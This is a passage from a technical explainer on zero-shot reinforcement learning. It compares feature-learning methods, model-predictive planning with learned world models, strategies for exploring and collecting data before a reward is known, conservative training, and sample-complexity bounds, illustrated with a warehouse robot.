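*Laplacian features* vary as slowly as possible along recorded trajectories. Their loss pulls the features of consecutive states together, while a penalty keeps the features distinct so that they cannot all become constant. On the ring, this produces the sines and cosines, slowest first. The method needs only pairs of consecutive states, without actions, but it treats movement as equally easy in both directions. The features also depend on the behaviour in the data, so two nearby places will get different features if the recorded robot rarely went from one to the other. Touati and colleagues tried ten kinds of features with successor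 features and found that only Laplacian features were reliable.

Di Ventura and colleagues describe *Hilbert representations*, or HILP, as placing states in a space where the distance between two points matches the number of steps needed to travel between the states. The vector z is a direction in that space, and the training reward for a move from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, which is positive if the robot moves in that direction. To handle a new reward, the agent finds the z whose training reward fits it best. This geometry suits navigation, but it can't represent trips that take longer one way than the other, because distance in the space is the same in both directions. If a conveyor belt carries the robot from A to B in 5 seconds and the way back takes 60, no placement of the two points can represent both times.

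*Proto successor measures* use the fact that an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there, after discounting. These conservation rules are linear equations, so every policy's visits are a fixed pattern plus a weighted sum of basis patterns, and only the weights differ between policies. Given a reward, the agent looks for the weights that collect the most reward without making any visit count negative. This avoids tying the features to one family of policies, but requires a search when the reward arrives. It also assumes that a small basis is enough, although an exact one for 10,000 states and five actions would have 40,000 patterns.

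*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) learns features by predicting other features. A *state encoder* encodes the current state for control, and a *task encoder* ψ determines which rewards the agent can represent. A predictor T takes the encoded state, an action and z, and estimates the discounted sum of the task features along the path of π_z. Its training target is the task features of the next state plus γ times its own estimate from there. A matching predictor in the opposite direction trains the task encoder.

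The two encoders can keep different information. For the warehouse robot, the state encoder might keep wheel speeds, which matter for steering, while the task encoder keeps the layout of the aisles. TD-JEPA does not have to reconstruct the original observation, which is useful with camera images, where it did particularly well. Bagatella and colleagues prove that the features do not collapse and that they recover a compressed successor measure, but only when the number of states is finite, the predictors are linear and training begins from a suitable starting point. In practice, they use nonlinear networks and add penalties to keep the features distinct.

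Ollivier derives features from the return they will eventually produce, which none of these methods does. The derivation covers three kinds of random reward: an independent random value for every state and action, a single random goal, and several scattered goals with random sizes and signs. The best features are the same for all three. In a deterministic environment with a discount near 1, they are the strongest patterns in the average of a reference policy's long-run visits and the same visits run backwards in time.

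Laplacian features also average the two directions of time, but over single steps, before adding up visits over the long run. The two averages give the same result if every move is as likely as its reverse. This is never true for a robot whose state includes its speed, because reversing a move would require it to reverse its speed in a single action. FB compresses the long-run visits directly but does not average the two directions of time. Ollivier suggests that Laplacian features and FB both did well in earlier comparisons because they come close to the best features.

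The best features also depend on the discount factor γ. As γ falls, fine local detail becomes more valuable than broad patterns, so a representation that suits long delivery routes may be poor for quick manoeuvres. Ollivier also shows that the usual training error, which measures how far the predicted values are from satisfying their recursion, depends only on the number of features, not on which ones, when averaged over random rewards. Choosing the feature set with the lowest error may therefore gain nothing, and it is better to compare the returns of the resulting policies. These results hold for policies close to the reference policy, and Ollivier does not provide an algorithm for learning the best features.

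### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some objectives depend on the whole pattern of places a robot visits. For example, the owner might want it to use two equally good routes equally often, to spread the wear on the floor. No per-step reward can express this. If one route has a higher reward, the best policy always takes it. If the rewards are equal, always taking the left route is as good as alternating. Since FB picks the action with the highest score, it may never produce a policy that splits its choices evenly between the routes.

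*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a bonus for randomness during training. The length of z then controls how random the policy is. A length of zero gives a uniformly random policy, and as the length approaches 1, the policy approaches the deterministic one that ordinary FB would choose. The owner of the robot with two routes would want a z with length close to zero.

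Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, this larger family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best for any objective that is a differentiable function of the visits. Such objectives include exploring evenly and matching a demonstrator's visits. The proof doesn't provide a way to choose the vector, and the average of r(s)B(s) can't be computed without a reward r. The agent therefore has to try many vectors, estimate the visits each would produce, and keep the best. This requires no new training, but the search makes the method a borderline case of zero-shot learning. The guarantee also depends on the same exact factorization as ordinary FB, so a vector with few dimensions can still leave out visits that the objective depends on.

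## Replanning for a new reward with a learned model

The owner of a planner with a learned model can replace the reward between decisions because the planner needs no stored policies, whereas a task vector can only select among policies the network has already learned.

### The planning loop

The standard procedure is *model-predictive control*. At every decision, the robot does the following:

1. It encodes its current observation as a state.
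2. It proposes many sequences of actions, all of the same length, called the *horizon*.
3. For each sequence, it uses the learned model to predict the resulting states, one step at a time.
4. It scores the predicted states with the new reward. Planners usually work with a *cost*, which is the reward with its sign reversed.
5. It uses the scores to improve the proposals, and may repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
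6. It executes the first action, observes the result and starts again.

A common algorithm for this loop is *model predictive path integral control*, or MPPI. It starts from one plan and adds random noise to produce many variations. After scoring them, it averages the variations, giving sequence i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−Cᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Cⱼ/λ),

where Cᵢ is the cost of the sequence and λ sets how strongly the average favours the cheapest ones. The robot executes the first action of the averaged plan. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the rest of the plan, shifted forward by one step, becomes the starting point for the next decision.

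Suppose the warehouse robot considers three ways of starting a trip, with λ = 1:

| Speed in the first step | Predicted time | Predicted battery use | Weight if time is the cost | Weight if battery is the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 | 5 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 m/s | 3 | 3 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| 1 m/s | 5 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.705 |

The averaged plan starts at about 1.8 m/s when the owner wants speed and 1.2 m/s when the owner wants to save battery, even though the predictions are identical in both cases.

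The cost function can have any form, as *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (2022) notes, and MPPI does not need its derivatives. The owner could add a penalty for driving fast past the office, as long as the predicted state includes position and speed. The successor features for parcels and battery could not express this penalty.

Replanning takes more computation per decision than running a stored policy. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, used MPPI with 500 action sequences and a horizon of 16 steps. At those settings, one decision takes 500 × 16 = 8,000 single-step predictions, and an episode of 200 decisions takes 1.6 million. A stored policy needs one pass through its network per decision.

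### What survives a change of reward

The transition model carries over to a new reward because its state predictions don't depend on the reward. The encoder that produces those states also carries over if it was trained without the reward. The value function and policy don't carry over, because the value function predicts returns under the old reward and the policy was trained to maximize them.

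Losing the value function matters because plans are short. At ten decisions a second, a horizon of 16 steps covers 1.6 seconds. If the only reward is at a dock 20 seconds away, every action sequence gets the same score and the planner cannot choose between them. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) describes the usual remedy of adding a value function at the end of the plan to account for everything beyond the horizon. After a change of reward, that value function would steer the robot towards its old objective. The owner then has to train a new one, plan much further ahead, or write a reward that gives credit for getting closer to the dock.

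Planners of the TD-MPC family use such a value function. Their training loss combines errors in the predicted reward, value and next state (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reward and value errors depend on the training reward and also shape the encoder, so the encoded state may leave out information that only a later reward would need. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trained one agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. This shows that one agent can handle many tasks whose rewards were available in training, but not that it can accept a new reward.

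Dreamer and its successors learn their states partly by reconstructing camera images, which provides a training signal even without a reward. However, they act through a policy and a value function trained on imagined trajectories. A new reward requires retraining both, although this may not require new experience.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) tested this early on in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, with an agent called Plan2Explore. The agent explored with simulated bodies for 3.5 million steps without a reward and learned a model from the images. The researchers then supplied a reward function, used it to label the stored data, and trained a reward predictor and a policy inside the model. Plan2Explore's average return over 20 tasks was 564, or 81 percent of the 695 that Dreamer reached with the task's reward throughout. Results varied widely between tasks.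 Plan2Explore did better than Dreamer at making a one-legged hopper hop (433 against 337) but much worse at making a four-legged robot walk (183 against 921).

The same study shows that a learned model can be useless for a new reward if its training data doesn't cover the relevant behavior, even though the environment's dynamics haven't changed. Dreamer learned a model of a simulated cheetah while collecting data only for running forward. New policies trained in that model to run backward and to flip in either direction performed about as poorly as with randomly collected data.

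### Planning towards a goal image

More recent systems skip the policy training and plan directly. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) encodes images with a frozen, pretrained vision network and trains a model to predict the next encoding from recorded actions. A person sets the objective by supplying a picture of the desired end state. The system then searches for a plan that minimizes the squared distance between the last predicted encoding and the encoding of the picture.

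DINO-WM searches with the cross-entropy method, which is similar to MPPI. The method repeatedly keeps the best action sequences and samples new ones around them. Zhou and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the same recordings, without rewards, and planned with those models. The table gives success rates over 50 pairs of starts and goals.

| Model | Maze | Two rooms joined by a door | Two-joint arm | Pushing a block |
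|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the zeros to the missing reward signal, without which TD-MPC2 did not learn useful state representations. They did not train a TD-MPC2 model on one reward and then test it on another, so the result shows only that the method needs some reward to learn from.

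In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used images as goals for real robots. They trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, without rewards or success labels. They tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on the same kind of arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. The arm always reached a target position. It picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of trials and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a policy that learned to imitate recorded actions and also accepts goal images, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent, respectively.

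These results required more human guidance than "zero-shot" suggests. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied three pictures (the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place) and switched between them after fixed numbers of steps. The planner looked only one action ahead in the timed tests. When the arm was given a single picture of a grasped box, it succeeded in 25 percent of trials. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

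Later models reduced the compute needed for this kind of planning. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and predictor with 15 million parameters on one GPU in a few hours. Their model uses about 200 times fewer units than DINO-WM to encode an image and plans up to 48 times faster, with competitive success rates.

DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel all take a goal image, so none of them can accept "go to bay 14, but use as little charge as possible on the way" without modification. This limit comes from the cost function rather than the planning loop. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) observes that developers of such models, which predict encodings instead of pixels, have so far written the cost function by hand after training, as a distance to the goal. A developer could replace this distance with a reward predictor fitted to labelled states,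 like the one in Plan2Explore, without changing the world model.

Replanning for a new reward would work only if the model's encoding contains what that reward depends on. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) shows that an encoder can avoid outright collapse by keeping its outputs varied, yet still omit physical quantities that planning needs. Also training the encoder to predict those quantities improved planning, but someone has to choose the quantities in advance, as with hand-picked successor features.

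### Planner against policies on the same data

Sobal and colleagues compared a planner with five kinds of policy on 23 reward-free datasets from simple navigation tasks. One was HILP, the zero-shot method that represents tasks as directions in a learned space. The other four learned to reach or imitate goals. In one environment, the agent had 200 steps to get from one room to a goal in another.

| Method | Success with good data | Success if no recording passes through the door |
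|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL, the best goal-conditioned policy | 96% | 26% |
| Planner | 80% | 34% |

With plentiful, good data, the planner was the worst of the six methods. It outperformed the others when data was scarce, still reaching nearly 50 percent success with a few thousand transitions instead of three million. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the planner benefits less from good data because it learns only the environment's dynamics, while the policies can also learn from the skilled behaviour in the data.

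They then changed the objective without retraining. A second agent chased the first, which had to stay away from it for 100 steps. They could not test the goal-conditioned policies, which can only move towards a state. They reversed the sign of the planner's cost, so that the planner maximized the distance to the chaser, and reversed HILP's direction vector. The planner escaped more often than HILP and stayed farther away.

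This is direct evidence that a planner can take on a new objective, but the only one tested was the exact opposite of the agents' previous objective. The comparison also left out forward-backward representations. It therefore doesn't show that planning beats policy families on rewards in general. On the simulated humanoid, a planner did collect more reward than the selected policies, but it did not have to rely on a learned model.

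The planner most clearly outperformed the policies when the maze layout changed rather than the reward. After training on five layouts, it found its way through new ones, while all the policies failed more often as the layouts became less familiar. On a single fixed maze, every method succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. A model that has learned how walls stop movement can apply this to a wall in a new place, whereas a policy must have learned the way around it. An owner who often rearranges the shelves may therefore prefer a planner even if the reward never changes.

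### Computing time per decision

Planning time depends as much on the model's size as on the number of predictions. Assran and colleagues also used Cosmos, a model that generates video frames, to plan for the same arm.

| Planner | Sequences per decision | Single-step predictions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues | 500 | 8,000 | 0.07 seconds |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16 seconds |
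| Cosmos | 800 | 800 | 4 minutes |

Sobal and colleagues' planner makes the same number of predictions as V-JEPA 2-AC, but its predictor has about 0.8 million parameters, compared with about 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC. With Cosmos, one pick-and-place attempt would take more than an hour.

Even the fast planner was about 100 times slower than a policy, taking 13.44 seconds per episode against 0.12. In the break-even formula, the retargeting effort c is incurred once per new reward for a stored policy, but for a planner it keeps growing as long as the robot works. At ten decisions a second, the fast planner would need about 16 hours of computing for each day of operation, and the policy about 9 minutes. Where speed matters, Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy on the planner's output, which makes sense once an objective seems likely to last.

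Giving the planner better actions to consider also saves time. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to predict states and to suggest actions like those in its data. The planner scores these suggestions instead of random sequences. Planning was 32.3 times faster than with the cross-entropy method, and average success on tasks involving contact with objects was 89.7 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for earlier models of this type. Because the suggestions follow recorded behaviour, they may help less when a new reward calls for unusual actions.

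### Long plans and errors in the model

Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate. An error that grew by 10 percent at every step would be 4.6 times as large after 16 steps and 117 times as large after 50. Replanning limits this growth because each new plan starts from an observation instead of a prediction. When Zhou and colleagues had DINO-WM execute whole plans without new observations, its success rate fell from 98 to 80 percent in the maze and from 96 to 74 percent in the two rooms.

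Longer plans are also harder to search for. With five possible actions, there are about 150 billion sequences of 16 steps, and a planner that samples 500 may miss all the good ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that search difficulty can limit performance even with a strong model, so more accurate predictions may not be enough. In tests by Fu and colleagues, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 10.9 to only 46.2 percent.

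One solution is to plan at two timescales. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a model that predicts over long time spans to choose intermediate states, and a second model to plan the individual actions that lead to each. The method needs no task-specific reward or extra policy. It used up to three times less compute than single-level planning, which never succeeded at one of the tasks. *H-JEPA* (2026) also found that planning on several levels gave better results with a fraction of the compute.

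A planner can also exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose 500 plans are equally good, and the model scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The model will then overrate the top-scoring plan by about 3. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can cut through the corner of a shelf, the search will tend to find that shortcut because of its high score. MPPI's averaging reduces this effect only when several plans have similar scores. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends checking imagined results against physical ones.

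Changing the reward makes this problem worse because the search moves to parts of the model that no earlier objective tested. Good results under one reward are therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate enough for the next. As Jeen notes, methods that learn from stored data often penalize plans that pass through unfamiliar states. One way to detect these states is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it still applies when the reward changes, but it also discourages the robot from pursuing any objective that requires entering unfamiliar states.

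### Planning over whole policies

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) combines planning with a trained policy family by planning a sequence of task vectors instead of actions. Its model generates a state that the policy π_z might reach after a random number of steps, in effect sampling from the successor measure.

Consider a plan that follows one policy, has a 10 percent chance at each step of switching to a second, and then stays with the second. With γ = 0.99, the value of the plan is the average of

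100 × (0.09 r(S₁) + 0.91 r(S₂))

over many samples. S₁ is a state that the model generates for the first policy, and S₂ is one that it generates for the second policy, starting from S₁. The weights reflect how much of the discounted future the robot spends under each policy. Two predictions thus cover a future that averages 100 steps, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. The reward r can be any function of the state, including one outside the span of the learned features, because the planner evaluates it directly.

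On long navigation and manipulation tasks, this gave on average three times the performance of planning single actions with a one-step model, and it consistently improved on using the stored policies without planning. The tasks came from OGBench, a benchmark built around reaching goals, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of reward. The planner can only combine behaviours that the policies already have. If none of the policies can drive quietly, no sequence of task vectors will make the robot quiet, even though the planner can measure the noise.

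## Collecting training data before the reward is known

Policy families and learned models both depend on stored transitions, which someone has to collect before the reward exists. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant state and action space those transitions contain. The later reward determines which parts are relevant, so whoever collects the data must either guess what people will want or try to cover everything.

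### What gaps in the data do

Suppose the warehouse robot has never driven up the loading ramp, and the owner later rewards it for being at the top. No stored state earns the reward, so a forward-backward representation (FB) gets a task vector of zero, which doesn't direct the robot anywhere. The owner could instead compute B for a state on the ramp, but neither F nor B was trained there. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) states that the data has to cover the states that the best policy for the later reward would visit. The data doesn't need to contain a complete trip, because training can join segments from different recordings.

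Missing actions are harder to notice. FB's training target uses the action that the current policy rates highest in the next state. If the data doesn't contain that action, no transition can correct the prediction for it. An agent that learns by interaction would try an overrated action and get a poor result, but one that learns from stored data never tries it. The errors also build up from step to step. If the policy picks an action that the network overrates by 0.5 in every state, the total overestimate approaches 0.5γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is about 50, or half the highest possible return for rewards between 0 and 1.

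In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) found that forward-backward (FB) representations predicted higher values in a simulated maze when the dataset was smaller and poorer, even though the actual returns were low. They then removed every leftward action from a maze dataset. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals, but FB reached neither because it overestimated the value of the missing actions.

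### Exploring without a task

The standard test bed for data collection is ExORL, which Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) built in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. They let an agent explore a simulated environment without a reward, usually for a million transitions, then labelled the transitions with a reward and trained a policy on them. They compared nine ways of exploring: random actions, and eight methods that seek out prediction errors, spread visits over the state space, or learn a set of distinct skills.

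A common choice from the first group is *random network distillation* (RND). A fixed network with random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list for the states visited so far. The second network's errors are large in unfamiliar states, and the exploring agent receives these errors as its reward.

Exploratory data was much more reusable than data from a single task. On a simulated two-legged walker, policies trained on exploratory data scored on average 106 percent more over four tasks than policies trained on the experience of an agent that had learned to stand. One exploratory dataset was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, but not running. Results improved as the datasets grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, but running scores began to level off before reaching the optimum.

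Seeking novelty can also produce data of little use. With a robot arm, random actions beat all eight exploration methods. Those methods had sent the arm to positions outside its workspace, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. A warehouse robot that explores for novelty might likewise spend its time stuck behind shelves.

Yarats and colleagues trained a new policy for each reward, so their results measure how useful the data is rather than how well zero-shot methods work. Researchers studying zero-shot methods have since used the same datasets. *SUAF* (2026) trains on five million RND transitions in each of two ExORL environments and computes task vectors from a separate 100,000 transitions. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) also trains on ExORL data.

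### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

RND sends the agent to unfamiliar states even when FB already predicts them well. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, instead guide exploration by FB's own uncertainty. They train several forward maps with a single backward map and measure uncertainty by how much the forward maps disagree. The forward maps must share B because rotating F and B together changes both but not their product. With separate backward maps, two forward maps could disagree while predicting the same visits.

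The agent samples many task vectors z. For each one, every forward map predicts the value F·z of the action that π_z would take. The agent then follows the policy whose predictions vary most, and chooses again after 100 steps. Suppose a robot's four maps predict values of 6, 7, 7 and 8 for a fast-delivery policy and 1, 4, 9 and 14 for a policy that drives in reverse. Both sets average 7, but their variances are 0.5 and 24.5, so the robot practises driving in reverse.

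Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks in five simulated environments, with ten training runs each. The agent needed considerably less experience than FB with randomly chosen task vectors, although the advantage was smaller for the simulated cheetah. Its final scores were similar or better, so the main gain is needing less data. Purely random actions did poorly. Choosing a new vector every 100 steps instead of once per 1,000-step episode helped noticeably only for the hopper and the maze.

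Hu and colleagues found a more serious problem with random task vectors when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. The data became less varied as training went on, and the robot dragged its feet. Penalizing the dragging made its gait more natural but reduced exploration further, probably because standing still avoids the penalty.

Their remedy, FB-MEBE, estimates how crowded each region of the stored data is and sends the robot towards rare states. It picks a stored state s with probability proportional to 1/density² and follows the policy for z = B(s). A state in a region ten times as crowded is therefore 100 times less likely to be picked. The robot explores this way 80 percent of the time and uses random vectors z the rest of the time.

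FB-MEBE had the highest average return on 17 tasks that required specified velocities. The other methods handled moderate speeds but did much worse at high speeds, which were rare in plain FB's data. Its policies also worked on a real robot without fine-tuning. However, FB-MEBE did worse than some alternatives at holding small tilt angles, which ordinary exploration already covers well. Hu and colleagues set the method to vary horizontal velocity for one set of tasks and body orientation for the other. Choosing these quantities in advance makes exploration manageable, but it requires some knowledge of the later rewards.

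### Demonstrations and ordinary logs

Jeen and colleagues note that running an exploratory agent on a real system can be slow, costly or dangerous. Simulation avoids the danger if a good simulator exists. Otherwise, the training data can come from recordings of people or of the robot's normal work.

Human motion contains coordinated movements that random exploration would rarely find, and it can also guide a humanoid's own exploration. But it needs adapting to the robot's body. *SONIC* (2025) started with about 700 hours of recorded motion and kept 611 after removing movements its robot couldn't perform, such as climbing stairs. Many machines, including four-legged robots, have no large motion collection.

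Logs from a real machine's ordinary operation are easy and safe to collect, but they cover a narrow range of behavior because an ordinary controller repeats what works. For example, logs from years of deliveries along the same three aisles may contain almost no information about a fourth aisle, or about driving slowly in the first three.

Adding some exploratory data to the logs may be enough to train policies for new tasks. Yarats and colleagues mixed task data with exploratory data, keeping the total at a million transitions. Policies for new tasks did nearly as well with 25 percent exploratory data as with 100 percent. The experiments were in simulation and trained a separate policy for each reward, but they suggest that an owner with large logs should first try a limited amount of deliberate exploration.

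### More data or more varied data

Studies from 2026 suggest that variety in training data matters more than volume. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used five nested sets of human motion to train a humanoid to follow target poses. To measure coverage, they grouped the features of motion frames into clusters, drew samples of equal size from each set, and calculated the share of clusters that each sample reached.

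| Training set | Clusters reached |
|---|---|
| One third of one collection | 93.7% |
| Two thirds of that collection | 93.5% |
| All of its training motions | 93.7% |
| Several collections | 98.3% |
| All collections | 99.95% |

Tripling the data from one collection barely improved the robot's tracking. Adding other collections improved it substantially on test motions from new sources, but hardly at all on held-out motions from the first collection. More varied data therefore helps when it resembles what the robot will later have to do. The robot was given a set of poses as its goal rather than a reward, so the study is indirect evidence about zero-shot reinforcement learning.

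Other robot studies also found that varied data helps. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), a robot policy made 50 percent progress on its tasks after training on diverse data and 33 percent after training on repetitive data, with the same model size and number of steps. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) found that, for the same total hours, recordings from more places helped more than longer recordings from the same places. An owner with several warehouses should therefore collect some data from each. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) adds that a varied collection needs balance, because otherwise training still favours the most frequent movements.

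Training data needs variety even if it shows good behaviour. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) trained FB on mixtures of random and expert movement in a maze, and results got steadily worse as expert data replaced random data. The test favoured varied data, because scores were higher for finding many different behaviours. Still, expert paths cover only a narrow part of the maze, and a later reward may lie elsewhere.

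### Training conservatively on poor data

If better data isn't available, *conservative* training can at least reduce overestimation. Jeen and colleagues add a penalty to FB's loss:

α × (average F·z of the highest-rated actions − average F·z of the recorded actions).

Minimizing the penalty lowers the values of actions that the network rates highly without support from the data. If the highest-rated actions are the recorded ones, the two averages are equal and the penalty disappears. Training adjusts the penalty's strength, α, automatically because fixed values gave unreliable results. Conservative methods for a single reward apply the penalty to one Q-function, whereas this version, VC-FB, applies it to task vectors drawn from the whole family. A second version, MC-FB, lowers predicted visits instead of values.

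Jeen and colleagues tested both on 17 tasks in four ExORL environments, using data from RND, from a skill-learning method and from random actions. The scores are averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Training data | FB | MC-FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions per dataset | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |

On the small datasets, VC-FB scored about 50 percent more than FB and 20 percent more than CQL, a conservative algorithm that trained separately for each reward. But VC-FB's gain over FB was 49 points, while training FB on the full datasets raised its score by 157, so conservatism recovered only about a third of the score lost to missing data. VC-FB still did badly on the small dataset of random actions, as did almost every other method.

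Narrower data was even harder to learn from. On D4RL, a benchmark whose data comes from agents trained for one task, FB reached 10 percent of CQL's score and VC-FB reached about 68 percent. D4RL is the closest of these tests to using a robot's ordinary logs.

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) presents BREEZE, a method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions in part of its training. For each state, BREEZE learns a value that approximates the best value among the actions recorded there. The loss for F·z uses this value instead of the value of an action that the policy proposes. A generative model then suggests actions similar to those in the data, and the robot takes the one with the highest predicted value.

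With 100,000 transitions, BREEZE scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and environment. On the walker with RND data, it scored 525, against 350 for VC-FB and 264 for FB. Part of the gain comes from larger changes to the networks, and BREEZE needs more computing to generate actions. Zheng and colleagues also report the best average score reached at any point in training, and an owner without test rewards could not identify that point. In their runs on full datasets, VC-FB scored below plain FB in 10 of 12 cases, but Jeen and colleagues found a slight gain. Conservatism is therefore safer for small datasets than for large ones.

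Features can avoid the problem too. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) learns them by predicting the next encoded states from recorded actions only, with a penalty that keeps the features distinct. These features beat those of every competing method on five of six D4RL tasks. All the policies were also penalised for straying from recorded behaviour, so the difference came from the features. The paper's guarantee still depends on how far the states visited by the best policy differ from those in the data, and it does not cover states the data never reached.

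### Checking coverage before deployment

An owner can look for gaps before the robot acts on a new reward:

1. Write several plausible rewards and apply them to the stored states. If few states earn a high reward, the data is missing the states that matter.
2. Cluster the states and actions, and count how many clusters the data reaches. The clusters should include examples from the intended use, because a region missing from every dataset would otherwise not appear at all.
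3. Compare the actions that the policy chooses with those recorded in similar states.
4. Inspect the predictions. Visit counts cannot be negative, yet Zheng and colleagues found many negative and enormous values in FB's predictions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any predicted return above 100 is also wrong.
5. Train several forward maps and measure their disagreement for the new task vector.
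6. Run short trials in simulation or under supervision, and compare the predicted return with the actual one.

The maps in step 5 can agree and still be wrong, so they don't replace the trials. The prediction in step 6 is F(s, a, z)·z_r, using z_r before any rescaling.

The trials also help distinguish a badly stated objective from poor data coverage. If the owner rewards speed but forgets to penalize noise, the robot collects a high reward, but its noise disturbs people in the office. If the data lacks the necessary actions, the robot collects little reward even though the network predicts a lot.

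| Problem | Return under the written reward | Distinguishing sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly stated reward | High | The owner dislikes the behaviour | Rewrite the reward |
| Missing states | Low | Few stored states earn a high reward | Collect data there |
| Missing actions | Low | Predicted return is far above actual return | Collect data or train conservatively |
| Poor task vector or representation | Low | A policy trained on the same data for this reward does well | Improve the reward samples or the representation |

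The test in the last row takes the most resources, but it repeats ExORL's procedure of labelling the data and training on it. The owner should use a conservative algorithm, since an ordinary one might also fail through overestimation. Noisy sensors can cause similar failures on well-covered data. Jeen separated two cases by adding noise to different inputs. Noise in B's input made FB misidentify the task, and noise in the inputs to F and the policy made it misidentify the robot's state.

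## What exploration without a reward costs in theory

Experiments on data collection show which datasets helped in particular simulators. Theory is about how much data any method needs in the hardest environment, and how much more it needs if nobody has chosen the reward yet. The exact answers apply to environments with a finite number of states. They show that the amount of data needed depends heavily on how much the owner can say about future rewards before the robot starts exploring.

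### Known, hidden and arbitrary rewards

*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes an agent needs before it can guarantee a good policy. In the usual form of the guarantee, given in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), the policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The environment has S states and A actions. An episode lasts H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

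The guarantee can cover different sets of rewards, as Ridel and Cohen (2026) explain in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*:

- With a *known reward*, the agent sees the reward while exploring and can concentrate on what matters for it.
- In *reward-agnostic exploration*, the reward stays hidden until exploration ends, but it comes from a fixed set of limited size.
- In *reward-free exploration*, one dataset has to be good enough for every possible reward, including one that someone designs after inspecting the data.

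Suppose a warehouse owner fixes 50 objectives before the robot starts and keeps them hidden from it. This is the reward-agnostic setting. If the owner instead watches the robot and keeps rewriting the reward, the setting is closer to reward-free, because the later rewards depend on the data.

The best current bounds, without constants and logarithms of the other quantities, are:

| Rewards covered | Episodes needed |
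|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH³/ε² |
| M rewards, all known before exploration | SAH³ log M/ε² |
| A limited set, hidden during exploration | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |
| Every reward | S²AH³/ε² |

### How the reward-free bound was settled

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward-free setting. Their agent works as follows:

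1. For each state and each step of the episode, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learns policies that get there.
2. It collects data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When the real reward arrives, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

The agent can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since they add almost nothing to any return. With 1,000 states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that probability is one in two million. Step 4 uses a learned model and a planner, so the guarantee doesn't cover the further losses from compressing policies into a short task vector.

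Jin and colleagues proved that about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, and that any method needs at least about S²AH²/ε². Ménard and colleagues lowered the upper bound to S²AH³/ε² in 2021. Ridel and Cohen raised the lower bound to the same level in February 2026, so the two bounds now match up to constants and logarithms.

### Where the extra factor of S comes from

The reward-free bound is S times the bound for one known reward, because preparing for an arbitrary reward requires the agent to know whole probability distributions rather than only estimate averages.

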